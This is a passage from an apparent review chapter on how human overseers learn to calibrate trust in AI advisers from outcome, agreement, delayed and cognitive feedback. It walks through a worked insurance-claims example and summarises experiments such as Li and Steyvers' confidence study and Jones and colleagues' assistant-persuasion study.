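Suppose the insurance overseer expects the advice on handwritten claims to be right 80% of the time, and her learning rate is 0.2. Correct advice on the next such claim raises her expectation to 84%, and wrong advice lowers it to 64%. Over many handwritten claims, her expectation drifts down to the true figure of 55% and then fluctuates around it, typically by about 17 points. Three correct recommendations in a row would raise it from 55% to 77%. That is above her own accuracy of 75%, so she would start following advice she ought to reject. A learning rate of 0.05 would cut the fluctuation to about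 eight points, but her expectation would then take 14 handwritten claims, instead of three, to fall halfway from 80% to 55%. Only a fifth of claims are handwritten, so she would have to see about 70 claims in all.

In one of Ong and colleagues' tasks, 104 adults, half of them autistic, chose 20 times between two pictures, one of which had the higher value 70% of the time. The best-fitting version of the rule also adjusted the value of the picture the person had not chosen. An overseer can learn in the same way, since a wrong recommendation to pay means that refusing would have been right. The average learning rate was 0.39 for the autistic participants and 0.34 for the others. At these rates, the last five outcomes carry about 90% of the weight. That may be suitable for 20 trials, but an overseer who learned this way over thousands of claims would often react to short runs of luck.

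The example also assumed that the overseer keeps a separate expectation for handwritten claims. If she keeps a single expectation for all claims, she learns only the overall accuracy of 83% under the same rule. With several cues, the rule gives each cue a weight, sums the weights of the cues present to form the expectation, and uses the same error to adjust all of those weights. In some versions, the weights of noticeable cues change faster. But the rule can only adjust the weights of cues that the person is already tracking.

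Another of Ong and colleagues' tasks shows how hard it can be to find the right cue. Participants saw abstract pictures that varied in four features and sorted them into two invented art periods. Only one feature mattered, such as whether most of the dots were black or white. An answer counted as correct if it was the more likely one, so anyone who found the feature could score 100%. When the feature predicted the period perfectly, scores rose from about 62% in the first 50 trials to 71% in the last 50. When it predicted the period only 75% of the time, they rose from 58% to 61%. In another task, all four features mattered, and average scores stayed between 55% and 64% over 128 trials, with little sign of improvement.

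### Testing hypotheses about a cue

On the second account, people come to a task with ideas about which cues might matter and how. Klayman (1988), in *When Half Right is not Half Bad*, compares them to informal scientists. They take their first hypotheses from what they know of the world. If they know nothing useful, they fall back on a default, usually "the more of this, the more of that". In Klayman's experiments, people seldom had hypotheses about how much more, or about one cue changing the meaning of another.

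The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that these hypotheses come to mind in a regular order. Holzworth summarises five experiments, with 140 students, that Brehmer published in 1974. The first three measured how readily people thought of four kinds of relation. A rising straight line came to mind more readily than a falling one, and a curved relation came last. In the fourth, the more readily a relation came to mind, the faster people learned it. In the fifth, people reported their thoughts as they worked, and they tried the hypotheses in the same order.

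People may even impose a relation where there is none. In 1963 Carroll had participants learn pairs of positions, which in some conditions were matched at random. When they reproduced the pairs, their answers still varied smoothly from one position to the next.

Klayman explains the order by what a person has to notice and remember. People can discover that a cue matters by noticing that more of it tends to go with better or worse results. To learn a curve, they must also notice that the effect of a change in the cue depends on its starting level. For example, if an adviser fails on very short and very long claims, extra length sometimes goes with better advice and sometimes with worse, so an overseer may well conclude that length is irrelevant.

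Noisy outcomes make any hypothesis hard to test. A surprising result may be due to chance or may mean that the hypothesis is wrong, and even if the hypothesis is wrong, the result doesn't show what to change. In the insurance office, the overseer's best hypothesis is that she should distrust the adviser on handwritten claims. But the adviser is right on 55% of those claims, and each time it is right, the outcome will seem to count against her hypothesis.

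Klayman describes two opposite mistakes. People may cling to a hypothesis by blaming every failure on chance, or they may underestimate chance and drop a good hypothesis after a few failures. He cites a 1980 paper by Brehmer, *In one word: not from experience*, among the studies that found the second mistake. In the same office, an overseer who believes in the confidence label may excuse its failures, while a colleague who has found the handwriting problem may stop believing in it after three correct recommendations.

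People can learn more from the same outcomes if they start with a good hypothesis. In a 1981 study by Colin Camerer, MBA students predicted a commodities market in which the effect of price changes depended on the volume of trade. Students learned this from outcomes if the names of the cues suggested it. They did not learn it from the same outcomes with unnamed cues, or from the names without outcomes. If this carries over to AI advisers, telling an overseer that scanned documents sometimes cause trouble might help her learn from outcomes that she would otherwise forget.

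The evidence on wrong hypotheses is mixed. Some studies that Klayman reviews found that a task with misleading names was at least as hard as one with no names. Others found that people learned named relations better than abstract ones, even if the relations were absurd. In a 1986 experiment by Janet Sniezek, the data implied that temperatures rise north from the equator. Some participants invented elaborate theories of the weather to explain this, then used them to make sense of later outcomes.

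### Can experiments separate the two accounts?

A simple prediction-error rule treats positive and negative relations alike, so if the learner starts with no opinion, a weight should fall from zero as fast as it would rise. Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*. They told 107 students that two computer players were placing tokens in three boxes, and that whoever had more tokens in at least two boxes won the round. On each of 400 trials, a student opened one box, saw both players' tokens in it, guessed the winner and learned whether the guess was right. In fact, only one box carried any information, and it was a correct guide on 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of trials, depending on the condition. The player with more tokens in that box tended to win for about half of the students, while the player with fewer tended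 to win for the rest.

Among students with the usual relation, those whose box was right 95% or 100% of the time soon learned to open it. Those whose box was right 75% or 85% of the time improved only a little, though they chose it more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Students with the reversed relation used the informative box less than those with the usual relation, and this difference appeared mainly when the box was highly reliable. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that people build a causal picture of the task, which a simple prediction-error rule does not include.

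However, the evidence for the effect of reversal is weak. Across all conditions, the data were only about 1.2 times as likely with the effect in the statistical model as without it. The students had also learned the reversed relation, because when they opened the informative box, they picked the player it favoured on 78% to 96% of trials, depending on the box's reliability. They did worse at choosing which box to open, possibly because the reversed results clashed with the rules of the game they had been told about.

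A prediction-error rule can also produce slower learning of negative relations if the learner starts with a positive weight, since the weight must first fall to zero. The two accounts are partly compatible, because hypotheses may determine which cues a person tracks and where the weights start, and prediction errors may then adjust the weights. The accounts differ more clearly over whether people change their minds suddenly. A smooth average learning curve can't show whether they do, because the group average rises gradually even if each person switches abruptly at a different trial.

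### When outcome feedback teaches little or does harm

An experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) suggests that outcome feedback can interfere with people's use of knowledge they already have. Thirty undergraduates worked on a task with several uncertain cues. Some received the correct answer after each trial, some received information about the task's properties, and some received both. Holzworth reports the study's conclusion that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance.

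The prediction-error rule suggests one way this could happen. Someone who already has the right weights will still be surprised by noisy outcomes. If she adjusts her weights after every surprise, she moves away from the right ones and back again, and her judgments become less consistent. In terms of the lens model equation, her knowledge (*G*) may stay high on average while her consistency (*R*ₛ) falls. A year earlier, Hammond and Summers had argued that poor performance often comes from this lack of control rather than a lack of knowledge. In an unpublished experiment, also from 1973, Connolly and Miklausich varied the amount of error in the outcome feedback. More error lowered performance mainly by reducing participants' control, which fits Hammond and Summers's view.

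In the 1973 experiment, the harm from seeing outcomes occurred among people who also had better information. An overseer who has only outcomes can't do better by ignoring them, unless someone can tell her what she would have learned from them. The experiment also had only 30 students in three conditions, so its estimate of the harm is rough.

Noise also slows learning in people who start with no knowledge of the task. In 1966 Uhl gave students 360 trials in tasks where the cues accounted for all, two thirds, one third or none of the variation in the outcome. Their performance fell steadily as the cues accounted for less of the variation.

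People also have more trouble learning negative relations than positive ones. Björkman found in 1965 that twelve-year-olds learned a rising line better than a falling one, and in 1973 Brehmer found that high-school students learned positive relations faster than negative ones. In 1968, Naylor and Clark gave 90 undergraduates 200 trials each with a single cue, whose correlation with the outcome ranged from −0.80 to +0.80. Those with a positive relation relied on the cue more consistently than its validity warranted, and those with a negative relation did so less. An overseer might therefore be slower to learn "the longer the claim, the worse the advice" than "the longer the claim, the better the advice", even if length were equally informative in both cases.

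People struggle with curved rules partly because they have trouble applying them. In 1971 Brehmer asked people only to use a rule to assign numbers to lines, and they were more skilled with straight-line rules than with U-shaped ones. Deane, Hammond and Summers proposed in 1972 that poor results in nonlinear tasks reflect two separate problems, acquiring the knowledge and applying it.

People can still learn from outcome feedback, as the early three-cue experiments by Summers and by Peterson and colleagues showed. With enough practice, they can even learn curved relations. Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) asked 64 undergraduates to estimate the age of simulated blood cells over 640 trials. The students tended to begin with a straight-line rule, but most came to match the relation in their version of the task, including those whose relation was multiplicative or exponential. Edgell and Castellan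 (1973) found that people could also learn from outcomes when only the combination of two cues mattered, as with the insurance adviser whose errors depended on label and handwriting together.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave people a much easier problem, with a single strong cue and immediate feedback. They recruited 200 people online for a session of about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct or wrong, then learned whether that judgment was right. Each correct judgment earned one cent.

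Watching the dots did not help, because their numbers were in fact equal, and neither did always agreeing with the AI, which was right half the time. Only the confidence score was informative, and its meaning depended on the participant's condition. The table gives typical scores, calculated from the distributions that generated them, and average accuracy over the first and last ten trials.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
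|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within 50 trials. At first, those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its correct ones. So a poorly calibrated confidence score need not mislead people for long if it still separates right answers from wrong ones and people see the outcomes.

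The reversed score was harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they trusted the AI when it was confident, which was when it was usually wrong. By the end they were well above chance on average, but many still had not learned. Li and Steyvers called people non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the reversed condition 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% in the others. The true share may be slightly higher, since someone who guesses has about a 13% chance of scoring above 60%.

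### A model of the learning, with one update

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a version of the prediction-error rule. Participants turn the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own expectation *v* that it is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Both sides use log odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The intercept *b* is a person's baseline trust, the part of her expectation that doesn't depend on the score. The slope *w* is her sensitivity to the score. A slope of zero means that she ignores it, and a negative slope means that she trusts the AI less when it is more confident. After each trial, with *g* equal to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the two change as follows:

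*b* increases by α_b × (*g* − *v*)

*w* increases by α_w × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The model's estimates of the average starting values were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. People therefore initially expected an AI that reported 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time.

Suppose someone with these starting values sees the AI make a mistake at 90% confidence. Let both learning rates be 0.18, a figure chosen for illustration. (It is the value around which Li and Steyvers centred their prior assumptions about the rates.)

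1. The log odds of 0.9 are 2.197, so her expectation in log odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116. That is a probability of about 0.89.
2. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
3. Her baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
4. Her sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
5. At 90% confidence, her expectation is now 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.18 in log odds, or about 0.76.

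One mistake has lowered her expectation that the AI will be right at that confidence level by 13 percentage points. If the AI had been right, her expectation would have risen by only one point, from 0.89 to 0.90, because she already expected it to be right.

The mistake also changes what she expects at other confidence levels. At 10% confidence, her expectation rises from 0.29 to 0.43, although she has seen no low-confidence advice, because she is now less sure that the score is informative. Generalizing in this way lets people learn from few cases when one rule covers the whole scale, but it could mislead them if an adviser's confidence were unreliable only at the top.

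Over the session, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident AI. Sensitivity rose in both conditions from about 0.5 to nearly 3, so the change in baseline trust is hard to interpret on its own. The confidence level at which a person is undecided depends on the ratio of *b* to *w*, and is about 30% at the average starting values. With the overconfident AI, it rose to about 66% by the end, most of the way to the best cut-off of 75%. With the underconfident AI, it was still about 29%, close to the best cut-off of 25%. People in that condition seem to have started with roughly the right cut-off and learned mainly to apply it more consistently.

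The model allows different learning rates for right and wrong advice. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was higher after errors (0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it was higher after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the most informative feedback. They may be right, but participants couldn't know in advance which outcomes would be informative, and each rate is a single value fitted to the whole session. The differences between the rates may partly compensate for an error in the model's simple learning rule.

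In the reversed condition, learners ended with an average slope of −2.15, and non-learners with 0.01. When the AI was wrong, the learners' rate for changing the slope was 0.50, compared with 0.015 for non-learners. These rates describe the difference more than they explain it, because they come from the same choices that separated the two groups. Klayman's account suggests that non-learners may have found that "more confident, more often right" was failing and put the failures down to chance, or dropped the idea without trying its opposite. Nobody asked them what they were thinking, so we can't tell which from the data.

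The model matched participants' choices on 75% of trials. It assumes that someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will say "correct" on 80% of such trials. Someone who always picks the more likely answer would break this assumption. The estimates of *b* and *w* therefore describe patterns of choice, and may not reflect what people would report if asked how likely the AI was to be right.

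### How much harder an overseer's task is

Li and Steyvers designed the confidence score to be easy to learn from. An ideal observer using it could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. If we reduce the score to "above or below the best cut-off", its validity is about 0.94, compared with 0.37 for the handwriting tag and 0.13 for the confidence label in the insurance office. The results from Uhl and from Wang and colleagues suggest that people would learn much more slowly from cues as weak as the tag and the label.

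The participants also had no competing cues to rule out, apart from the dots. In 1973 Castellan gave 595 undergraduates a task with one useful cue and varying numbers of useless ones. The useless cues lowered performance, and this effect shrank over 400 trials but did not disappear. People may also undervalue rare cues such as the handwriting tag. Bauer found in 1972 that people underestimated the validity of the less frequent of two cues and overestimated that of the more frequent one.

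The AI in the experiment was wrong on about 25 of 50 trials, but the insurance adviser is wrong on only eight or nine claims in 50. Four or five of those errors would fall on the ten or so handwritten claims, which is enough to suggest a pattern to someone looking for one. The confidence label would be harder to judge. With 25 claims under each label, the low-confidence advice would be right more often than the high-confidence advice in about one in eight sets of 50 claims.

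An adviser that is usually right also gives an overseer less reason to look for problems. A participant who ignored the AI's confidence was right only half the time and could see that something was wrong. But an overseer who follows all the advice is right 83% of the time, and finding the handwriting problem would help her get only about two more claims in 50 right.

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that participants couldn't check the AI's answers for themselves. An overseer often can, at least in part, which may make her task easier in this respect. But participants learned the truth immediately on every trial, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. In an insurance office, it may take months to learn the truth about a claim, and a claimant whose valid claim was refused may never contest the decision.

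## Feedback that is missing, selective or late

An insurance overseer may never learn whether a claim was valid, may learn it only for some claims, or may learn it months later. When people see no outcomes, they tend to keep the level of trust they started with or judge the adviser by how often it agrees with them. If they see outcomes only when they follow the advice, unjustified distrust can last indefinitely. When outcomes come late, people have to work out which of many earlier decisions led to them.

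### Five conversations with an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments on what people learn about a language model with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of them with the model, one at a time, and answered each again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the experimenters recorded whether the participant switched.

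The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and left out the assistant that was right half the time. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Assistant right four times | Right twice | Never right |
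|---|---|---|---|
| First, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant had felt unsure about.

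With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without it, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. (The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be chance, with a p-value of .35.)

In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation regardless of its record, so everyone who switched to its answer made a mistake. Of the students who had seen the good assistant proved right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. The students who received feedback had learned that the assistant was usually right, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. The experiments tested only whether people learn an assistant's overall accuracy. Each assistant was good or bad as a whole, and no cue marked the questions on which the half-right assistant would fail, so the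 results do not show whether missing feedback also prevents people from learning when an assistant is reliable.

Some participants in the third experiment received a one-line hint from the assistant instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the hint when the assistant had always been right, and 6% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can evidently learn from an adviser's record without conversation, though conversation made the assistant far more persuasive.

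Students without feedback resisted some of the false claims. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. But rejecting its false answers didn't make them rely on it less later. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the bad assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet ended up following both equally. Perhaps they had doubts too weak to act on, or perhaps they worked out their ratings afterwards from how often they remembered disagreeing.

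The fourth experiment gave everyone feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50%. By the last conversation, 90% switched if GPT-5 had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people mainly lose it when they see errors. However, one exploratory comparison found that a good record raised GPT-5's success at persuading people from 74% to 90%. Still, if trust starts this high, an overseer who never sees an outcome is more likely to over-rely on a bad adviser than to under-rely on a good one.

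### Agreement with one's own view

People who can't check an adviser against the truth can check it against themselves. Suppose the overseer is right with probability *h* and the adviser with probability *r*, each decision has two options, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = *hr* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *h*) + (2*h* − 1)*r*

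A difference in the adviser's accuracy is multiplied by 2*h* − 1 to give the difference in the agreement rate. The insurance overseer is right 75% of the time (*h* = 0.75), so the factor is 0.5, and the 35-point gap between the adviser's accuracy on typed and handwritten claims becomes a gap of 17.5 points in agreement. She would need between four and five times as many claims to detect the handwriting problem from agreement as from outcomes.

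For someone who is right half the time, the factor is zero and agreement carries no information. This may be why students without feedback couldn't tell the assistants apart. The experimenters had picked four questions for the early conversations so that each student had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student twice. Jones and colleagues point out that this may have prevented students from learning from agreement, as people have done in other studies.

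In one such study, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (final version 2021), Pescetelli and Yeung found that people came to trust advisers who often agreed with them, especially when there was no feedback. Agreement counted for more if the person had been confident, which makes sense if people are more often right when they feel sure. If the overseer is right on 95% of the claims she feels sure about, the factor on those claims is 0.9, so nearly all of the adviser's handwriting problem would show up in how often they agree.

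*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) tested whether people also choose their advisers this way. Across nine experiments, 360 people got to know two computer advisers in turn, then chose which one would advise on each further question. In one task they judged which of two boxes held more dots, and in the other they dated historical events.

| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
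|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

Without feedback, people slightly preferred the more accurate adviser in the dots task, but not in the dates task. The formula helps to explain why. People were right on 71% of the dots questions, so an adviser with 80% accuracy agreed with them about eight percentage points more often than one with 60%. Over the 60 practice questions with each adviser, the better one agreed with them about five more times. In the dates task, people were right only 59% of the time and had 15 practice questions with each adviser. The better adviser would have agreed with them on about half a question more, which is too small a difference to notice.

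Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. Without feedback, people on average showed no preference between the agreeing adviser and the accurate one, whereas they would have preferred the agreeing one if they had simply counted agreements. Individuals ranged from always choosing one to always choosing the other. With feedback, people picked the agreeing adviser only 17% of the time.

An overseer also has to form her own view before she sees the advice if she is to learn anything from agreeing with it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI said "more likely over" or "more likely under". People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one, whether or not they had been told how accurate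 the AI was. Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs about the photographs, not about the AI. But their result suggests that an overseer who compares the advice with her final answers will miss many of the most informative disagreements, because the advice will already have changed her mind.

### Shared mistakes

The formula for agreement fails if the adviser and the overseer make the same errors. Suppose the same handwritten claims are hard for both the insurance overseer and the adviser, so that the adviser is wrong on every one she gets wrong, and on some others. She is still right on 75% of handwritten claims and the adviser on 55%. They are both right on 55% and both wrong on 25%, so they agree on 80%. On typed claims, where their errors are independent, they agree on only 70%. If she judged the adviser by agreement, she would conclude that it was most accurate on handwritten claims,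 when in fact it is least accurate on them.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, created a similar situation in an experiment. Their 301 participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and answered again, without learning any outcomes. The first 20 cases were ones on which people usually feel confident, and the majority view was right on 14 of them. Each participant saw one of three models. All three were also right on 14 cases, but one agreed with the majority on all 20, one on 14 and one on 8.

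On ten further cases, all three models gave the same predictions. People who had started with the most agreeable model followed these predictions more than people who had started with the least agreeable one, whether the predictions were right or wrong. They also considered their model more accurate and more competent. But the most agreeable model, which matched the majority on all 20 cases, had repeated the majority's six mistakes. The least agreeable model also made six mistakes, but on different cases. People relied on it least, although they could have learned the most from it because it was right wherever the majority was wrong.

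In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases before they went on to the last ten. Participants' reliance on the model then depended on that accuracy and no longer on how often it agreed with them. A single figure for overall accuracy can therefore keep people from relying on a model because it agrees with them.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

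In many jobs, a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. A college never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued that this lets people remain confident in poor judgment. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants would do well in a job, and an employer with no skill at choosing hires 500 of the 1,000. About 350 of those hired will succeed. The employer sees a success rate of 70% and never learns that about 350 of the rejected applicants would also have done well. Training and encouragement may raise that rate further, and the employer may take the credit for having chosen well.

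An overseer can fool herself in the same way about when to follow advice. Suppose the insurer investigates a claim only when her decision followed the adviser's recommendation. At first she follows all the advice and sees that it is right 83% of the time. Then she starts rejecting all low-confidence advice. This lowers her overall accuracy to 81.5%, but she sees results only for the advice she still follows, which is right 88% of the time, so the new policy looks like an improvement.

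A good policy can go out of date without her noticing. Suppose she rejects all advice on handwritten claims, which is the best policy while the adviser is right on 55% of them. An update then raises its accuracy on these claims to 85%. She should now follow all the advice, which would make her right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 85% = 89% of claims. But she sees outcomes only for the typed claims, where nothing has changed, so she stays at 87% and cannot learn from further experience of this kind that she could do two percentage points better.

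If the update had made the adviser worse on typed claims, she would have found out, because she follows that advice and sees the errors. Seeing outcomes only when she follows the advice therefore corrects too much trust but not too little, and a short run of bad luck can permanently stop her from following good advice. Suppose she uses the simple prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.2, initially expects the advice on typed claims to be right 80% of the time, and follows it as long as she expects it to do better than her own 75%. One error anywhere in the first six typed claims pushes her expectation below 75%. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, this happens to 47% of overseers. If they saw every outcome, they would start following the advice again after one or two correct recommendations. Because they see outcomes only when they follow it, they never start again, and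 they lose 15 points of accuracy on four fifths of their claims.

Which outcomes the overseer sees can also depend on what she decides, whether or not she follows the advice. If the insurer only discovers the truth about claims it has paid, she will find out when she wrongly paid a claim on the adviser's recommendation, but not when she wrongly refused one. An adviser that recommended refusing many valid claims could therefore look flawless to an overseer who always followed it.

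### Filling in what nobody saw

These examples assume that people learn nothing from a case without an outcome. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin and colleagues proposed instead that when people don't see an outcome, they store the one they expected. An employer who turns down an applicant would remember him as unsuitable, almost as if she had seen him fail. In their experiment, people who had learned from selective feedback did not make worse decisions than people who had seen every outcome. In *What Is Coded Into Memory in the Absence of Outcome Feedback?* (2010), Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin used three experiments to compare several assumptions about what people store on trials without feedback. The data supported the idea that people fill in the most likely outcome.

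This is more encouraging than Einhorn and Hogarth's argument would suggest. An employer who remembered only the people she had hired would think most applicants are suitable. If she is a reasonable judge, assuming that the applicants she rejected would have failed gives her a more balanced picture. But these assumed outcomes are only as accurate as her judgment, and they can't show her where it is wrong.

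An overseer who fills in missing outcomes with her own answers is judging the adviser by how often it agrees with her. If the insurance overseer decides a handwritten claim herself and assumes she was right, she will count the advice as correct whenever it matched her decision. Before the update, this happens on 52.5% of handwritten claims, close to the adviser's true accuracy of 55%. After the update, it happens on 67.5%. She may notice the improvement if she still looks at the advice, but she will estimate the adviser's accuracy at 67.5% when it is really 85%. Because her estimate is below her own accuracy of 75%, she will keep rejecting the advice. Even a perfect adviser would agree with her only 75% of the time, so she would think it no more accurate than she is.

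To find out whether the update improved the adviser, she needs outcomes from claims on which she would normally reject its advice. Suppose she follows the advice on a random tenth of handwritten claims, which is 20 in every 1,000 claims overall. If the adviser hasn't improved, she will see it get about 11 of the 20 right, and she will make about four extra mistakes. If it has improved, she will see it get about 17 right, and following the advice on all handwritten claims from then on will prevent 20 mistakes in every 1,000 claims. The insurer could avoid the four extra mistakes by instead investigating a sample of claims on which she rejected the advice.

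### Outcomes that come late

Late feedback can contain the same information as immediate feedback, but an overseer has to make many decisions before she gets it. Suppose the insurance overseer handles 20 claims a day and the first outcomes arrive after 60 working days. By then she will have decided 1,200 claims, including 240 handwritten ones. If she followed all the advice, she will have made about 48 more mistakes on the handwritten claims than if she had relied on her own judgment. And if the insurer updates the adviser every few weeks, each outcome will come from advice given by a version she no longer uses.

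She must also connect each outcome with the cues that were on her screen at the time. A record can do this for her by storing the handwriting tag and confidence label with the claim. Connecting them is harder when one result reflects many decisions, as in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026). The 26 participants, all video game players, each commanded a small fleet in six simulated naval battles. In each battle, they had five aircraft and up to seven minutes to deploy them. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's own carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player saw a final score at the end of each battle.

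The timing of the defence affected that score most. Players did better if they waited and sent aircraft out gradually, but the defence adviser tended to send several at once as soon as enemies appeared. The other adviser favoured attacking early, but the timing of the attack mattered less. A player who understood this would have overruled the defence adviser more often after a bad game.

After a bad game, players who kept the same defence often started their attacks later. They did this much less often after a good game, and chance would not easily explain the difference (p = .002). After heavy losses, players also shifted towards more defensive strategies overall, though this result was less certain (p = .043) and disappeared when Parakh and Feigh included games with small wins and losses. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and held back attacking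 aircraft as a reserve. Players changed how they responded to the attack adviser's recommendations but did not correct for the more harmful advice on defence.

The study can't show that delayed feedback caused this mistake, because no group received immediate feedback. The feedback also wasn't entirely late, since a running score was on the screen throughout each game. Players might have blamed the wrong adviser even if the final score had appeared at once, because they had to judge two advisers over seven decisions from that one score. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played. They also asked players after each game whether either adviser had given bad suggestions, but did not analyse the answers. The "best" defence was only the one that had worked best in these games. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that players who departed from the advice early then faced different situations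 and received different recommendations, which makes it harder to say what each player should have done.

The misplaced blame is still to be expected when a single result covers many decisions. If the insurance overseer received only a monthly accuracy figure of 83%, she couldn't tell from it that the advice was worse on handwritten claims. She could learn more by comparing months. If she followed all the advice, she would be right on about 86.5% of claims in a month when 10% were handwritten, and on about 79.5% in a month when 30% were. With several hundred claims a month, that difference would usually be visible. But she would have to suspect handwriting already to think of comparing months by their share of handwritten claims.

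## Feedback that describes the cues

If the insurer has kept records, it can tell the overseer that the adviser is right on 90% of typed claims and 55% of handwritten ones. Psychologists call this cognitive feedback. It describes how cues, outcomes and a person's own judgments are related, while outcome feedback gives the result of one case at a time.

A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts, which describe the left side of the lens model, the right side, and the match between the two.

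- Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome. An example is that the adviser does much worse on handwritten claims.
- Cognitive information describes how the person uses the cues. The insurer might tell the overseer that she often rejects low-confidence advice and treats handwritten and typed claims alike.
- Functional validity information describes how well her judgments fit the task. She might learn that her decisions to follow or reject the advice correlate only 0.09 with whether it is right.

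Task information can save an overseer a lot of work. Without it, she would need the outcomes of about 25 handwritten claims, or about 125 claims in all, to estimate the adviser's accuracy on them with a typical error of ten percentage points. She would also have to suspect that handwriting affected accuracy before she started counting. If she already knows the true figure, she has less reason to change her mind after each surprising result.

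Outcomes can be hard to learn from even when chance doesn't affect them. Adelman (1981) compared cognitive feedback with outcome feedback in tasks whose content gave people accurate hints, misleading hints or no hints about how the cues related to the outcome. When there were no hints, people performed better with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. With outcome feedback, they still had to work out the relation for themselves.

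*The Effects of Outcome and Process Feedback on Performance* (Johnson, 1990) describes a 1984 study by Jacoby and colleagues in which people who ignored outcome feedback performed better on a complex decision task. Ignoring outcomes may help some people, but the good performers may also have needed the feedback less. Jacoby and colleagues argued that people use feedback if it helps them explain past results or predict future ones, and otherwise ignore it.

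### Which part helps

The 1989 review suggested that task information was responsible for the benefits of cognitive feedback. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992) with 133 undergraduates, who predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and made the predictions again.

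All three groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback, but the group that received only cognitive information did not. Adding cognitive information, or both of the other parts, to task information brought no further improvement. Students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between groups, so asking people which feedback helps them may be a poor way to choose it.

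Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 undergraduates. Task information was again necessary for improvement. It made little difference whether the feedback appeared as numbers and text or as graphs, or whether the experimenters elaborated on it. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis was consistent with these results.

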